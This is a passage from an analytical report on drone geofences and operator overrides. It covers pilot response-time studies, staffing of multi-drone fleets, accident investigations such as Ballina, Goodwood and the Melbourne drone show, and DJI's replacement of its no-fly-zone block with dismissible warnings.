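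Link delay adds to all these times, which are measured from when the alert appears on the pilot's screen to when the pilot sends the command. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite travels about 72,000 kilometres each way, which takes 0.24 seconds, so the alert and the command together add about half a second, not counting processing. That is small compared with 8 seconds of human delay. It matters more in manual flight, where the pilot must wait to see the result of every correction, than for a pause or return command, which needs to cross the link only once.

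Delay also makes the information pilots act on out of date. In the experiments, pilots sometimes entered a smaller turn than the display recommended at that moment. Guendel and colleagues attribute this to pilots looking away from the guidance to type while the required turn kept growing.

### Alerts and displays that save time

Much of the human delay depends on the equipment. In NASA's first trial, two of the displays suggested a single manoeuvre and loaded it into the controls. With those displays, pilots took 2.2 and 3.3 seconds from first input to sending the command, compared with 7.7 and 8.8 seconds with the other two. Fern and colleagues found a similar drop, from 17.1 seconds to 5.5, when they added planning tools and a suggested manoeuvre to a display that was already part of the control screen.

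The best displays in Mueller and colleagues' trial drew coloured bands over the headings and heights to avoid. With these, pilots were responsible for losing separation in 4 to 6 per cent of encounters, compared with just under 20 per cent when they had only alerts. Pilots could watch a band grow towards their current heading, so some were ready to act the moment the alert sounded. An operator's map could give similar early warning of a geofence by showing where the drone will be in 10 seconds as well as where it is now.

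Putting information in the right place helps too, though not always by saving time. In *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, Santiago and Mueller (2015) found fewer losses of separation when traffic appeared on the pilot's main map instead of a separate screen. Fern and colleagues timed the pilots in the same experiment and found no significant difference in total response time. If anything, pilots made their first input about 5 seconds later with the combined display.

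The fastest reliable responses come from systems that leave the pilot almost nothing to work out. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, orders a specific turn, climb or descent. The pilot must respond within 5 seconds to the first order and within 2.5 seconds to later ones. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting* (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial with 16 military drone pilots in which the control station entered the ordered manoeuvre automatically and the pilot only had to check it and click "Send".

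*A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found that drone pilots consistently responded to the collision-avoidance system's orders within the 5-second limit. But they complied much less often when the system changed the ordered heading during a turn. Several said afterwards that the new order seemed redundant because the drone was already turning. Smith (2023) reports that helicopter pilots in an electric-aircraft simulator responded within 5 seconds to every order from a related system.

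In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) showed nine professional remote pilots videos of two displays, one showing bands to avoid and the other suggesting a complete route. Eight preferred the route and the ninth had no preference. The pilots also trusted the route more and thought it less risky. They did not fly with either display, so the study provides no evidence that a route saves time. In an earlier trial of the bands, which Stroeve and colleagues cite, pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond, including contact with the controller.

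These findings favour a spoken geofence alert that states the required action, paired with a single control that carries it out. They also count against autopilot behaviour such as PX4's failsafe pause, during which moving the sticks has no effect. An operator who reaches for the wrong control first loses the seconds that a better alert saved.

### What studies of drivers add

Far more people have taken part in experiments on taking over from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was more urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

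Conditions that slowed the typical driver also made response times vary more. A safety margin added to an average therefore shouldn't be fixed, but should grow if, for example, the average doubles because operators are busy.

The meta-analysis pooled averages from groups of drivers, and individual drivers could be much slower. Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote it, point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that collisions come from the outliers. They add that the meta-analysis covered how soon drivers took over, not how well they then drove. Liang (2025) cites it for the finding that drivers given more time generally take over later but perform better. NASA's pilots also responded later when they had more time, taking longer over corrective alerts than over warnings.

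Urgency, distraction and sound probably affect drone operators much as they affect drivers, but drivers' response times in seconds don't apply to drone operators. Drivers sit in the vehicle, so they can feel it brake or swerve, see the road directly, and reach a wheel and pedals they use every day. A drone operator usually has to work out from symbols on a screen which way the aircraft is moving, and feels nothing when it starts to drift. The operator's commands also have to reach the aircraft over a radio link.

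### Long quiet periods and misplaced trust

All these experiments kept people busy. NASA's pilots met about eight aircraft in 37 minutes and knew more were coming. The operator of an inspection drone may watch hundreds of normal flights before anything goes wrong. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the driving studies, drivers were slower the first time they had to take over, and a geofence operator may work for months before the first real breach.

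A company could reduce this problem with drills that send a simulated breach to the operator's screen at unpredictable times and record the response. This would give it data from the middle of an ordinary shift as well as from the start of a test.

Over-trust means relying on automation when it is wrong. The third experiment by Guendel and colleagues shows how easily this can happen. Fifty pilots flew some encounters with exact positions for the other aircraft and some with errors of about 90 metres (one standard deviation) in each horizontal direction. Their responses did not differ significantly between the two, and some said they had not noticed the change. The researchers deliberately kept the errors small, and such errors matter less when the required separation is over a kilometre, as it was here. But 90 metres is more than the 60-metre buffer in the earlier example.

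Sensor errors can also make pilots act when they shouldn't. In Mueller and colleagues' trial, half the pilots saw imperfect sensor data. When another aircraft passed safely 150 metres above or below, its displayed height sometimes jumped enough to set off a false alert, and some pilots turned away unnecessarily. A sensitive geofence alarm can also prompt unnecessary manoeuvres.

Pilots are reluctant to give up the final decision, even when they have little left to decide. Pilots in the ACAS Xu trial rated the accuracy of the traffic information 4.4 out of 5, but rated automatic execution of the manoeuvres only 2.5. Most wanted to keep authority in case the system ordered something undesirable. That is reasonable if the automation may be wrong and the pilot can tell, but a pilot who simply clicks "Send" on whatever appears adds delay and little protection.

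### One person, twenty drones

A common estimate of how many drones one person can handle is the fan-out, which *FleetScape* (2026) describes as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form it is

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a drone works usefully on one set of instructions, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to give them. If a drone works for 10 minutes after 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 600 / 30 = 20 drones, a number called the fan-out. This assumes that the drones need attention one after another.

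Suppose each of the 20 drones has a fault about once every 10 flight hours, and the operator has 60 seconds to correct each fault but needs only 10. The fleet then has about two faults an hour. The chance that another drone develops a fault during a correction is about 0.5 per cent, and that drone would wait no more than 10 seconds for the operator, so one operator is easily enough.

Now suppose a single cause, such as a wrong fence file or a jammer, affects all 20 drones at once. The operator corrects six in 60 seconds, and the other 14 cross the boundary. To keep all 20 inside, the operator would have to correct each one in 3 seconds. The average workload over a month could be almost the same in both cases, so it can't be used to judge whether the staffing is safe.

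A command that pauses every drone at once solves this problem only if the drones can still receive it and carry it out correctly. It would work if the drones had the wrong fence file, provided the operator recognised the pattern in time. It would not work if jamming had cut the command link, and if the drones shared a false position, they would all hold in the wrong place. Faults that can affect a whole fleet therefore need an automatic response on board each drone.

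*GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types. The person's measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. The paper concludes that people should set goals and limits, handle exceptions and give authorisation, while the aircraft do the time-critical work themselves.

However, workload may not reliably warn that operators are about to make more mistakes. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) tested how changes in the number of drones affect operators. When the number rose by four, workload stayed the same or fell, and accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it rose by eight, accuracy dropped in every case, but the differences in workload disappeared. A company that adds drones until its operators feel overloaded could therefore pass the point where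 they start making mistakes.

More drones also make it harder to understand an alert. *FleetScape* notes that many control stations spread information over separate camera views, data panels and flat maps, so the operator has to piece the situation together. Operators must also work out which way a drone is facing before they can steer it. When several alerts arrive together, the operator most needs the display to show which drone will reach its boundary first.

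### One required number of seconds

A regulator could simplify the rules by setting one time limit for every operator. Companies could design to it and inspectors could test it without debating human psychology. Such limits already exist, such as EASA's default reaction time of 1 second for sizing a buffer and the 5 seconds allowed for responding to a first ACAS Xu order.

The table compares several possible limits with the Lincoln Laboratory model of a response to an urgent warning.

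| Time allowed | Modelled responses that take longer |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 97% |
| 2 s | 91% |
| 5 s | 64% |
| 10 s | 28% |
| 20 s | 4% |
| 30 s | 0.6% |

EASA's 1 second looks far too short for an operator who starts from an alert. The comparison with NASA's pilots is a little unfair, because stopping a multicopter is simpler than choosing a new heading, but they took about 4 seconds on average after a warning just to touch the controls. One second is plausible only for someone already watching the drone with a hand on the correct control.

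Most of the modelled responses would miss the 5-second limit, but the pilots in the ACAS Xu trial met it consistently because their equipment had already chosen and entered the manoeuvre. The limit worked as a requirement on the whole system, including the alert and the controls. It would be unrealistic for an operator who has to diagnose a fault and choose between a pause, a return and a landing.

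A longer limit gives more people enough time to respond but requires a longer buffer. For the drone flying at 15 metres per second, raising the limit from 10 to 20 seconds lengthens the buffer from 179.5 to 329.5 metres. The extra time would also be unnecessary for a drone that moves slowly or has a one-click stop.

The measurements fit better with a rule that sets the share of responses that must succeed and lets each company show how much time its operators need. The test would have to measure the whole intervention time, count only correct commands, and include busy periods and unexpected alerts. If 59 independent trials in a row succeed within the claimed time, a company can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of responses will meet that time. To claim at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, it needs 299 successful trials in a row.

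Based on these figures, an operator should be able to deal with the slow spoofing attack described earlier, which leaves 111 seconds between the alarm and the breach. Pilots with basic displays needed 42 seconds for a final command, which would still be fast enough if the operator knows which commands work without satellites. With 10 to 20 seconds, the result depends heavily on the alert, the display and what else the operator is doing. A drone that will cross its boundary within 5 seconds needs an automatic response, unless all the operator has left to do is press a button.

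## What accident investigations found

Experiments with pilots measure how fast people respond when the controls work. In several accidents, the operator noticed the trouble quickly and gave a sensible command, but the drone did not execute it. In most of these cases, something was wrong before take-off, when the crew had time to correct it.

### Ballina: a home point 1,200 kilometres away

On 27 September 2016, a Vapor 55, a helicopter drone weighing 25 kilograms, disappeared during a test flight over a beach at Ballina, on the coast of New South Wales. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight from data stored at the ground station. The ATSB's *Loss of control involving remotely piloted aircraft Pulse Aerospace Vapor 55* (2017) gives this sequence:

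| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Take-off | The drone lifts off in front of a surf clubhouse |
| About 30 s | It enters manual mode at a height of 11 metres, and the pilot flies it with a joystick |
| About 7.5 min | The data link fails at a height of 38 metres |
| 2 to 30 s later | The drone switches to home mode and sets off for its stored home point |
| After that | The joystick has no effect, and the pilot loses sight of the drone |

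The ATSB's timeline gives a 30-second delay before home mode, but the ATSB also explains that the drone switches 2 seconds after losing the link in manual flight, and concludes that it did so in this case.

The stored home point was in the Coral Sea, about 1,200 kilometres to the north. The drone could fly for an hour at most, so it could not have reached it. The ground station last recorded the drone about 165 metres from its starting point, and an extensive search found nothing.

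The error began when the pilot prepared the map. The pilot copied a Google Earth image onto the ground station, marked one point in the north-west and one in the south-east, and entered the latitude and longitude of each. The software uses those two points to calculate the coordinates of anything the pilot then places on the image. The ground station assumed northern latitudes unless the user changed the setting, and the south-eastern marker ended up in the northern hemisphere. The software therefore treated the image, which showed a beach, as a map that crossed the equator.

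The home icon still appeared in the right place on the screen. If the marker's latitude was wrong only in its hemisphere, the software had spread the image over 57.6 degrees, from 28.8° south at the top to 28.8° north at the bottom. An icon one-fifth of the way down would then have a latitude of 28.8 − 57.6/5 = 17.3° south, close to the 17.2° that the ATSB found for the home point.

The pilot reported that they and an observer had checked the coordinates of every waypoint before the flight, yet four waypoints were in the northern hemisphere. The ground station could also show the plan's total distance and flying time, which would have been far too large for a flight along a beach, but the company's pre-flight checks did not include looking at those figures.

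The two markers also defined the rectangle in which the flight was supposed to take place, but the ATSB describes nothing on board that enforced it. A keep-in zone drawn on the same image would also have stretched across the equator, so the drone could have flown to its home point without breaching it. A distance limit measured from the take-off point would have worked, because that position came from the drone's own GPS receiver and was correct.

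In home mode, the drone ignored the joystick unless the pilot selected "hold" or "manual" in the ground station software. The manufacturer told the ATSB that the pilot should have used one of these commands. The pilot reported trying "hold", as taught in training, and getting no response, but the ATSB found no trace of the attempt in the ground station's data. Either command would have needed a working link, and the ATSB did not establish whether the link had recovered. The ATSB also noted that ordering the drone home would have sent it to the same wrong place even with a perfect link.

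Automatic flight can confuse a pilot by locking out the joystick, even in calm conditions. Australian Aviation's *Drone pilots warned to expect the ‘unexpected’ with UAVs* (2022) describes a June 2020 incident in which a pilot was taxiing a drone back to its hangar. The pilot had not completely switched off automatic mode, and the drone did not respond to the controls.

After the Ballina loss, the manufacturer kept north as the default because it thought changing the setting could weaken pre-flight checks. It also promised to review its training. The operating company added checks of entered data and looked into fitting separate tracking devices.

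### Goodwood: a kill switch that did nothing

On 4 July 2019, about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England watched a demonstration of the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95-kilogram drone with four rotors. It was a scaled-down version of a planned racing aircraft that would carry a person. The drone had no flight recorder, so the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) worked out its path from video. The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) allows the following timeline:

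| Time after take-off | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 5 s | The pilot loses control as the drone starts a turn. It levels itself and begins to climb |
| Moments later | The pilot alerts a colleague, who operates the kill switch without effect |
| 5 min 17 s | The drone reaches about 2,400 metres, in airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and its battery runs down |
| 7 min 10 s | It hits a field 875 metres from its take-off point and 40 metres from occupied houses |

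The drone had no satellite receiver, so it could not have a geofence, and people had to enforce the boundary by eye. The plan showed a display area, a safety zone 45 metres wide and, 30 metres beyond that, the guests' viewing platform. A spotter 150 metres from the pilot was supposed to warn if the drone drifted over the boundary, but nobody stood there. If the pilot lost control, the crew was to cut the motors so the drone would fall before reaching anyone.

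The UK aviation regulator, the CAA, limited the flight to a height of 20 metres and a speed of 11 metres per second. The drone would take 2.02 seconds to fall from 20 metres, so if it was flying at speed *v* towards a line at distance *d*, the crew had *d*/*v* − 2.02 seconds to operate the kill switch. The AAIB calculated these times for the first two speeds in the table. The last row uses the same formula with the highest speed the AAIB estimated for the flight.

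| Speed | To fall inside the safety zone (45 m) | To fall short of the platform (75 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m/s, the CAA's limit | 2.1 s | 4.8 s |
| 16.7 m/s, the company's stated maximum for the display | 0.7 s | 2.5 s |
| 25 m/s, the highest speed in the flight | None | 1.0 s |

The company's calculations, which the CAA checked, allowed no reaction time. EASA guidance published three months after the accident assumed 2 seconds. EASA's default is now 1 second.

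The company's procedure would have taken far longer. A pilot who lost the signal was to repeat "dark" over the radio while spotters looked for people in the way and moved them. The pilot would then try to regain the link by walking closer, and would call "kill" only if that failed. A colleague then had to type a command into a laptop, which passed it to a bare circuit board hanging from a USB cable.

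The pilot recognised the failure immediately, but the kill switch did not work. It had its own battery and radio frequency, but it stopped the motors by opening a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the power supply to the flight controller. Both systems therefore depended on that relay. They also shared a box, which the crew had taken from another Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before the accident. The company had not inspected the circuit boards between the two flights.

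The relay stayed closed when it had no power, so if the kill switch failed, the drone would keep flying and nobody would know until they needed the switch. The radio was one-way and could not confirm that the switch was still in contact. The crew had tested the kill switch on the ground but had not tested its range over the display area.

The AAIB could not establish exactly why the pilot lost control. The company blamed a radio conflict, probably made worse by wrong settings. The flight-control transmitter was set to 10 milliwatts, compared with 1 watt in earlier flights in Australia, and used a frequency the UK does not permit for such equipment in the air. The controller was designed to level the drone and keep the last throttle setting when it lost the link, which explains the climb.

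The AAIB considered it safer for the drone to cut its motors automatically as soon as it lost the link. It also favoured a relay that opens when the kill switch fails. Either change can bring down an otherwise working drone. Such a crash was acceptable over an empty display area, but would not have been if the drone had strayed over the guests.

The pilot strayed into the safety zone during parts of two of the four passes. The plan also relied on a satellite image from 2015, but the aerodrome had since moved the runway edge, which marked the display area, by 15 metres. The CAA had approved the flight without inspecting the drone, and the company's safety documents contained several untrue statements. For example, they described the kill switch as part of a "huge level" of redundancy, but it could only bring the drone down, not keep it flying.

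### Fire Scout and Stalker: a second command at the wrong moment

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout helicopter drone strayed towards Washington after losing its link. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off from Patuxent River in Maryland. The drone's lost-link procedure was to return to base, but it headed north-west instead. Public information about the case comes mainly from US Navy statements.

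ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) reports that the drone flew without contact for roughly 30 minutes and 23 miles (37 kilometres), an average of about 74 km/h. It entered the restricted airspace but was still about 40 miles from Washington, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. None of these accounts mentions a geofence. The lost-link procedure was supposed to keep the drone away from the city.

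The operators regained control of the drone by switching to a second ground control station, and landed it at a nearby airfield. While the link was down, they stayed in touch with the US aviation regulator, and the drone transmitted a lost-link code to air traffic controllers. The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) reports that a command apparently reached the drone just as it was about to begin its lost-link procedure, which it then abandoned.

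A similar sequence led to a crash in Australia on 24 October 2016. A Stalker XE, a drone that takes off vertically, was climbing at Mount Disappointment in Victoria when it entered the blind spot directly above the ground antenna. The ATSB's official investigation report, *Collision with terrain involving Lockheed Martin Stalker XE VTOL UAS*, found that the link failed for about 5.5 minutes.

The autopilot correctly ordered a return to the launch point. One second later, a coding error produced another command, which left the drone hovering and locked the operator out. The ATSB found that the lock remained even after the link came back. After the drone had spent 11 minutes at the power needed for a vertical climb, its wiring overheated, solder melted and it lost all power. Testing had not revealed the error. Chambers and colleagues found similar timing faults in simulation.

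Faster reactions would not have helped in either case. The Fire Scout's operators needed another way to communicate with the aircraft, which they had. The Stalker's operator had a working link but could not bypass the faulty software.

If operators cannot send commands to a drone and it has no onboard cut-off, it may keep flying until its fuel runs out. In May 2020, an experimental 25-kilogram drone with fuel for 90 hours flew off over Latvia, and authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport. Searchers found it in a tree 13 days later, according to the AAIB. The Register reported that a US fighter had earlier shot down an unresponsive MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan before it could cross the border.

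### Drone shows in Melbourne and Sydney

At a drone show, one pilot supervises hundreds of aircraft. On 14 July 2023, a company launched 500 small drones beside Victoria Harbour in Melbourne and lost 427 of them in the water. Each drone followed its own timed route, about 1.5 metres from its neighbours, and had no sensors to avoid collisions. A drone that crossed the geofence was meant to turn back automatically, and its motors were meant to stop if it stayed outside.

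The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructed the failure from a recording of the pilot's screen:

| Time after the launch command | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 s | The drones begin to take off |
| About 25 s | The screen shows errors for 45 drones, which are out of position |
| About 55 s | Another 78 are out of position |
| 56 s | The swarm automatically sets off for the show area |
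| By 86 s | More than half the drones show errors |
| 88 s | The pilot orders a hold, but has not selected any drones, so nothing happens |
| 93 s | A second hold command reaches every connected drone |
| 100 s | The pilot notices a drone flying away and tells the copilot to cut its motors |
| 135–155 s | The ground station loses contact with almost 400 drones |

The accident happened because winds in the show area were more than twice the manufacturer's limit of 8 metres per second. The last readings before launch were between 6 and 7, but they were taken at ground level. The pilot had remarked that nobody had measured the gusts at show height.

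The ground station displayed the wind speed in a corner of the screen throughout. Its software calculated the figure from how far the drones leaned and how fast their motors turned. An update had added this feature a few months earlier, and neither pilot knew about it. No alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told the ATSB that they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the reading.

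The swarm left the launch site about 31 seconds after the first errors. Pilots in NASA's trials responded to urgent alerts in less than a third of that time. But the Melbourne software classed a drone out of position as something to monitor, and the pilot was to step in only if the gap kept growing. The effective hold command came about 68 seconds after the first errors. The pilot's first attempt, made with no drones selected, accounted for 5 of those seconds.

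The hold command reached the drones, but by then many could not stay in place against the wind. A return order had the same problem, and sending the whole swarm home at once would probably have caused collisions. Some drones collided, others crossed the geofence, and automatic responses to the errors brought most of the swarm down into the harbour, where divers recovered 236 drones.

The pilot was also overloaded before launch. They were reprogramming the show to clear a boat's mast, answering the client's questions and doing some of the copilot's work. Moving the show raised its top to 126 metres, above the 120-metre limit in the company's approval, and the pilot knew this but went ahead. The ATSB did not consider that breach a cause of the accident. It recommended an active wind alarm and a procedure for telling pilots about software changes. The company now sends up single drones to measure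 the wind and has several points in the launch sequence where the crew can stop.

On 25 May 2026, another show lost 89 of its roughly 1,000 drones at Cockle Bay in Sydney, during the Vivid Sydney festival. The operator, SkyMagic, attributed the failure to an unexpected change in radio frequency that made some drones' positions less accurate. SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show* reports that affected drones began to land automatically, and that those that reached the geofence shut down and fell into the water. The pilots stopped the show, held the remaining drones in place and brought the unaffected ones back, according to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm*.

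This explanation comes from SkyMagic. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year. SkyMagic also told SBS News that no drone escaped the safety boundary. Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026) reports that six of the fallen drones landed on a boardwalk. Nobody reported an injury, and a festival spokesperson knew of no drone that had landed outside the exclusion zone.

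If the explanation is correct, the geofence used the same inaccurate positions and may have cut the motors of some drones that were inside the boundary or acted late on others. The flight data should show which happened. Nelson (2026) reported in *Earth-Bound* that the organisers replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks without waiting for the findings.

### Time to act, and what the override depended on

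The table leaves out Vivid Sydney because investigators had not established the cause.

| Accident | Already wrong before take-off | Time for a person to act | What the override depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballina | Home point in the wrong place | Ample before take-off, unknown after the link failed | The failed link, and a mode change to unlock the joystick |
| Goodwood | A kill switch that could fail unnoticed | 2.1 s at the permitted speed to stay inside the safety zone | A relay and a box that it shared with the flight controls |
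| Fire Scout | A software fault | Up to about 30 min without contact | The lost link, until a second ground station restored it |
| Stalker XE | A coding error | Several minutes | The software that had already failed |
| Melbourne | No wind reading at show height | About 31 s before the swarm left the launch site | The drones' ability to fly against the wind |

Of these accidents, only Melbourne's would clearly have gone differently with a faster decision during the flight. At Ballina, checking the planned distance before take-off would have helped more than any reaction afterwards. The Stalker's operator had minutes to act but no working command.

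A separate radio or battery does not make an override independent. The Goodwood kill switch had both but shared a relay with the system it was supposed to stop. In Melbourne, the hold command reached the drones, but the wind that had pushed them off course also prevented them from carrying it out. To know whether its override is independent, a company has to trace every part and condition the override depends on, through to the motors.

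Operators also need to know whether a command has worked. In another accident the AAIB investigated, a DJI Matrice M600 switched to manual flight after a position and compass error. By the time the pilot realised the return command was having no effect, the drone was out of sight, and it drifted until it hit the roof of a house. The AAIB recommended regular practice in flying without automatic modes. The opposite mistake destroyed a US military MQ-1B Predator drone in March 2016. Air Force Times (2017) reported that its crew quickly regained control but did not realise it, so they never moved the controls to keep it flying.

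At Ballina, an automatic cut-off like NASA's Safeguard could have ended the flight near the beach, unless its boundary came from the same faulty image. At Goodwood, a cut-off with its own way of stopping the motors could have brought the drone down inside the aerodrome. In Melbourne, a cut-off would have kept drones from drifting farther but saved few of them.

Cutting the Fire Scout's power at the boundary might have been worse than the breach, because the aircraft would have fallen on whatever was below. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* gives its maximum weight as 3,150 pounds, or about 1.4 tonnes. Controllers knew where it was, and the operators eventually landed it safely. A large drone therefore needs a second command route and a reliable automatic return as well as a power cut-off.

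### What case reports leave out

Investigators rarely examine flights in which a geofence or an operator prevented a breach. If operators tried an override 1,000 times and it worked 999 times, the accident files would contain only the one failure, and a reader could conclude that overrides never work. To correct this, the reader would also need the number of flights or attempted overrides. The AAIB cites 16 cases in 20 months in which pilots of one type of drone lost control, but 16 in 1,000 flights would be a far higher rate than 16 in a million.

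Investigators also tend to learn the least from the worst losses. Nobody recovered the Ballina drone, so investigators could not use its onboard data to determine whether the pilot's hold command reached it. At Goodwood, the company had disconnected wires and disposed of the battery cells before the AAIB could examine them. Seven weeks after the accident, the company submitted an occurrence report stating that the crew had deliberately not used the kill switch because the drone was over the crowd. The chief pilot later confirmed to the AAIB that events had happened differently.

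The depth of the investigations varies too. The ATSB describes its Ballina inquiry as limited in scope, while the Melbourne report draws on screen recordings, security cameras and data from the drones. These cases can show that a particular kind of failure is possible and how it unfolded. Researchers need records of ordinary flights, including uneventful ones, to estimate how often such failures happen.

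## What records of everyday flying show

DJI accounts for about 90 per cent of hobby drone sales in the United States, according to an estimate in Gizmodo's *DJI Stops Automatically Blocking Drone Flights Over Airports and Military Bases*. For more than a decade, its software blocked flights into many restricted places. DJI replaced the block with a warning that the pilot can dismiss, in parts of Europe in 2024 and in the US on 13 January 2025. If the block was preventing many incursions, their number should have risen after DJI removed it.

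### From a barrier to a warning

DJI introduced its first no-fly zones in 2013, when there were few rules for consumer drones. DJI describes them as a voluntary feature meant to keep pilots from entering restricted airspace by accident. In January 2015, after a drone crashed at the White House, the company released an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Fortune (2015) reported that most owners did not have to install it.

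A fuller version followed at the end of that year. Leswing (2015) explains in *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* that the app warned the pilot near a zone and the software stopped the drone from entering it. The startup AirMap supplied temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and stadiums.

Some pilots have a good reason to fly in a restricted place, such as inspecting planes for an airline. In some zones, they could unlock the drone themselves through a DJI account verified with a phone number and a credit card. For the strictest zones, they had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to review the request and issue a licence.

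In 2019, after drone sightings disrupted London's Gatwick Airport, DJI announced larger zones for major European airports. The Verge Today's *DJI will toughen up airport geofencing after recent drone disruption* describes the new zones as three-dimensional and shaped like bow ties, replacing flat circles.

DJI began to remove its geofence in January 2024, in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the rest of the EU in January 2025. In the US, DJI's app now shows the official map of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. The former no-fly zones are now "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert but the drone keeps flying.

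### The case for removal and the case against

DJI's old geofence often hindered people who had permission to fly. Near many US airports, pilots can get automatic approval through the FAA's LAANC system, but they still had to apply to DJI. DJI argues that this delay was unacceptable for police and rescue teams trying to save lives. The company had also based its airport zones on an international standard that did not always match the FAA's map, which left pilots unsure where they could fly.

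DJI's other main argument is that the law makes the pilot responsible. It points out that in more than ten years regulators had not made geofencing compulsory, choosing instead training, LAANC and Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight. Geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor from doing something wrong", said Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, in an interview quoted by DroneXL (2025). Some owners have bypassed manufacturers' geofences. DJI also reports "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but gives no figures.

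Critics worry more about pilots who mean no harm. IDGA reports that Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy team, warned of a "potentially enormous impact", especially among pilots who know less about airspace restrictions. Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* adds that hundreds of sensitive sites may now have to set up their own drone defences.

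The most concrete evidence for the fence comes from Tom Adams, who used to work on counter-drone teams. In Commercial UAV News, Adams recalls "dozens and dozens" of cases in which the team detected a DJI drone or its controller switching on and off inside restricted airspace. While the pilot tried to find out why the motors would not start, police had time to get there before take-off, and nobody had to jam the drone or bring it down. Adams also doubts that Remote ID can replace the fence, because the technology has limits and many older drones probably do not comply. Adams now works for DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment and could gain from concern about incursions, but Adams is arguing for a free feature that made such equipment less necessary.

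The disagreement is mainly about what kind of pilot enters restricted airspace. According to *Busy airspace* (Avitt, 2026), the US Forest Service sorts those it finds near wildfires into "criminal, careless or clueless". Pilots who do not know about a restriction may turn back if they read a warning, and a determined criminal can get past either a warning or a fence. A fence therefore helps most with careless pilots, who would dismiss a warning but would not go to the trouble of unlocking the drone. Neither DJI nor its critics estimate how many such pilots there are.

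### The Los Angeles collision

On 9 January 2025, a man launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, and it hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires, which had two crew on board. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* reports a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in the left wing and repair costs of at least $65,169. The plane landed safely but was out of service for about five days, according to Winton and Fry in the *Los Angeles Times*.

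DroneDJ's *No more automatic No-Fly Zones* identifies the drone as a DJI Mini. The collision happened while DJI's American geofence was still in place, so the fence's removal four days later did not cause it. DJI says it had planned the change months earlier.

The FAA had already banned drones near the fires. A drone that had this restriction in its data and enforced it should have stopped at the edge of the restricted area. The Justice Department's account does not mention the geofence, so it is unclear why the drone did not stop. The app may not have downloaded the restriction, DJI's data may not have included it, or the pilot may have been using old software.

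A drone flying at 15 metres per second takes almost three minutes to cover 2,500 metres. That is several times longer than NASA's pilots needed to respond to an alert, but a pilot who gets no alert and cannot see the drone has no reason to turn it back.

### Out-of-date and inaccurate maps

A temporary restriction has to get from the regulator to the manufacturer's data, then to the pilot's app and the drone. If the pilot's phone is offline, the drone keeps using the old map. The switch to FAA data did not fix this, because owners still have to connect the app to the internet and tap "Update".

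Even a map downloaded the same morning can be out of date. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA, describes a restriction over Indianapolis on 24 July 2024 to protect a visiting VIP. The FAA issued it at 9:26 a.m. local time, and it took effect at 11:15. It replaced an earlier notice that had the wrong time, so a pilot who had updated the map before the correction could have had the wrong hours. The researchers detected two drones flying in the area during the restriction and suspected that at least one belonged to the police.

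Permanent zones can be wrong too. In October 2023, three months before DJI removed its fence in Britain, the UK regulator, the CAA, issued a safety notice about the airspace maps built into drones. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023) describes the maps as "not always accurate" and advises pilots not to rely on them alone. The CAA also asked one unnamed "significant" manufacturer to correct its errors.

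A geofence blocks legal flights when a zone is too large and allows illegal ones when a zone is missing. A system that only warns the pilot causes less trouble when a zone is too large, because the pilot can still fly, but it is no better when a zone is missing. Pilots who rely on the app may take the lack of a warning as permission.

### Airport sightings before and after

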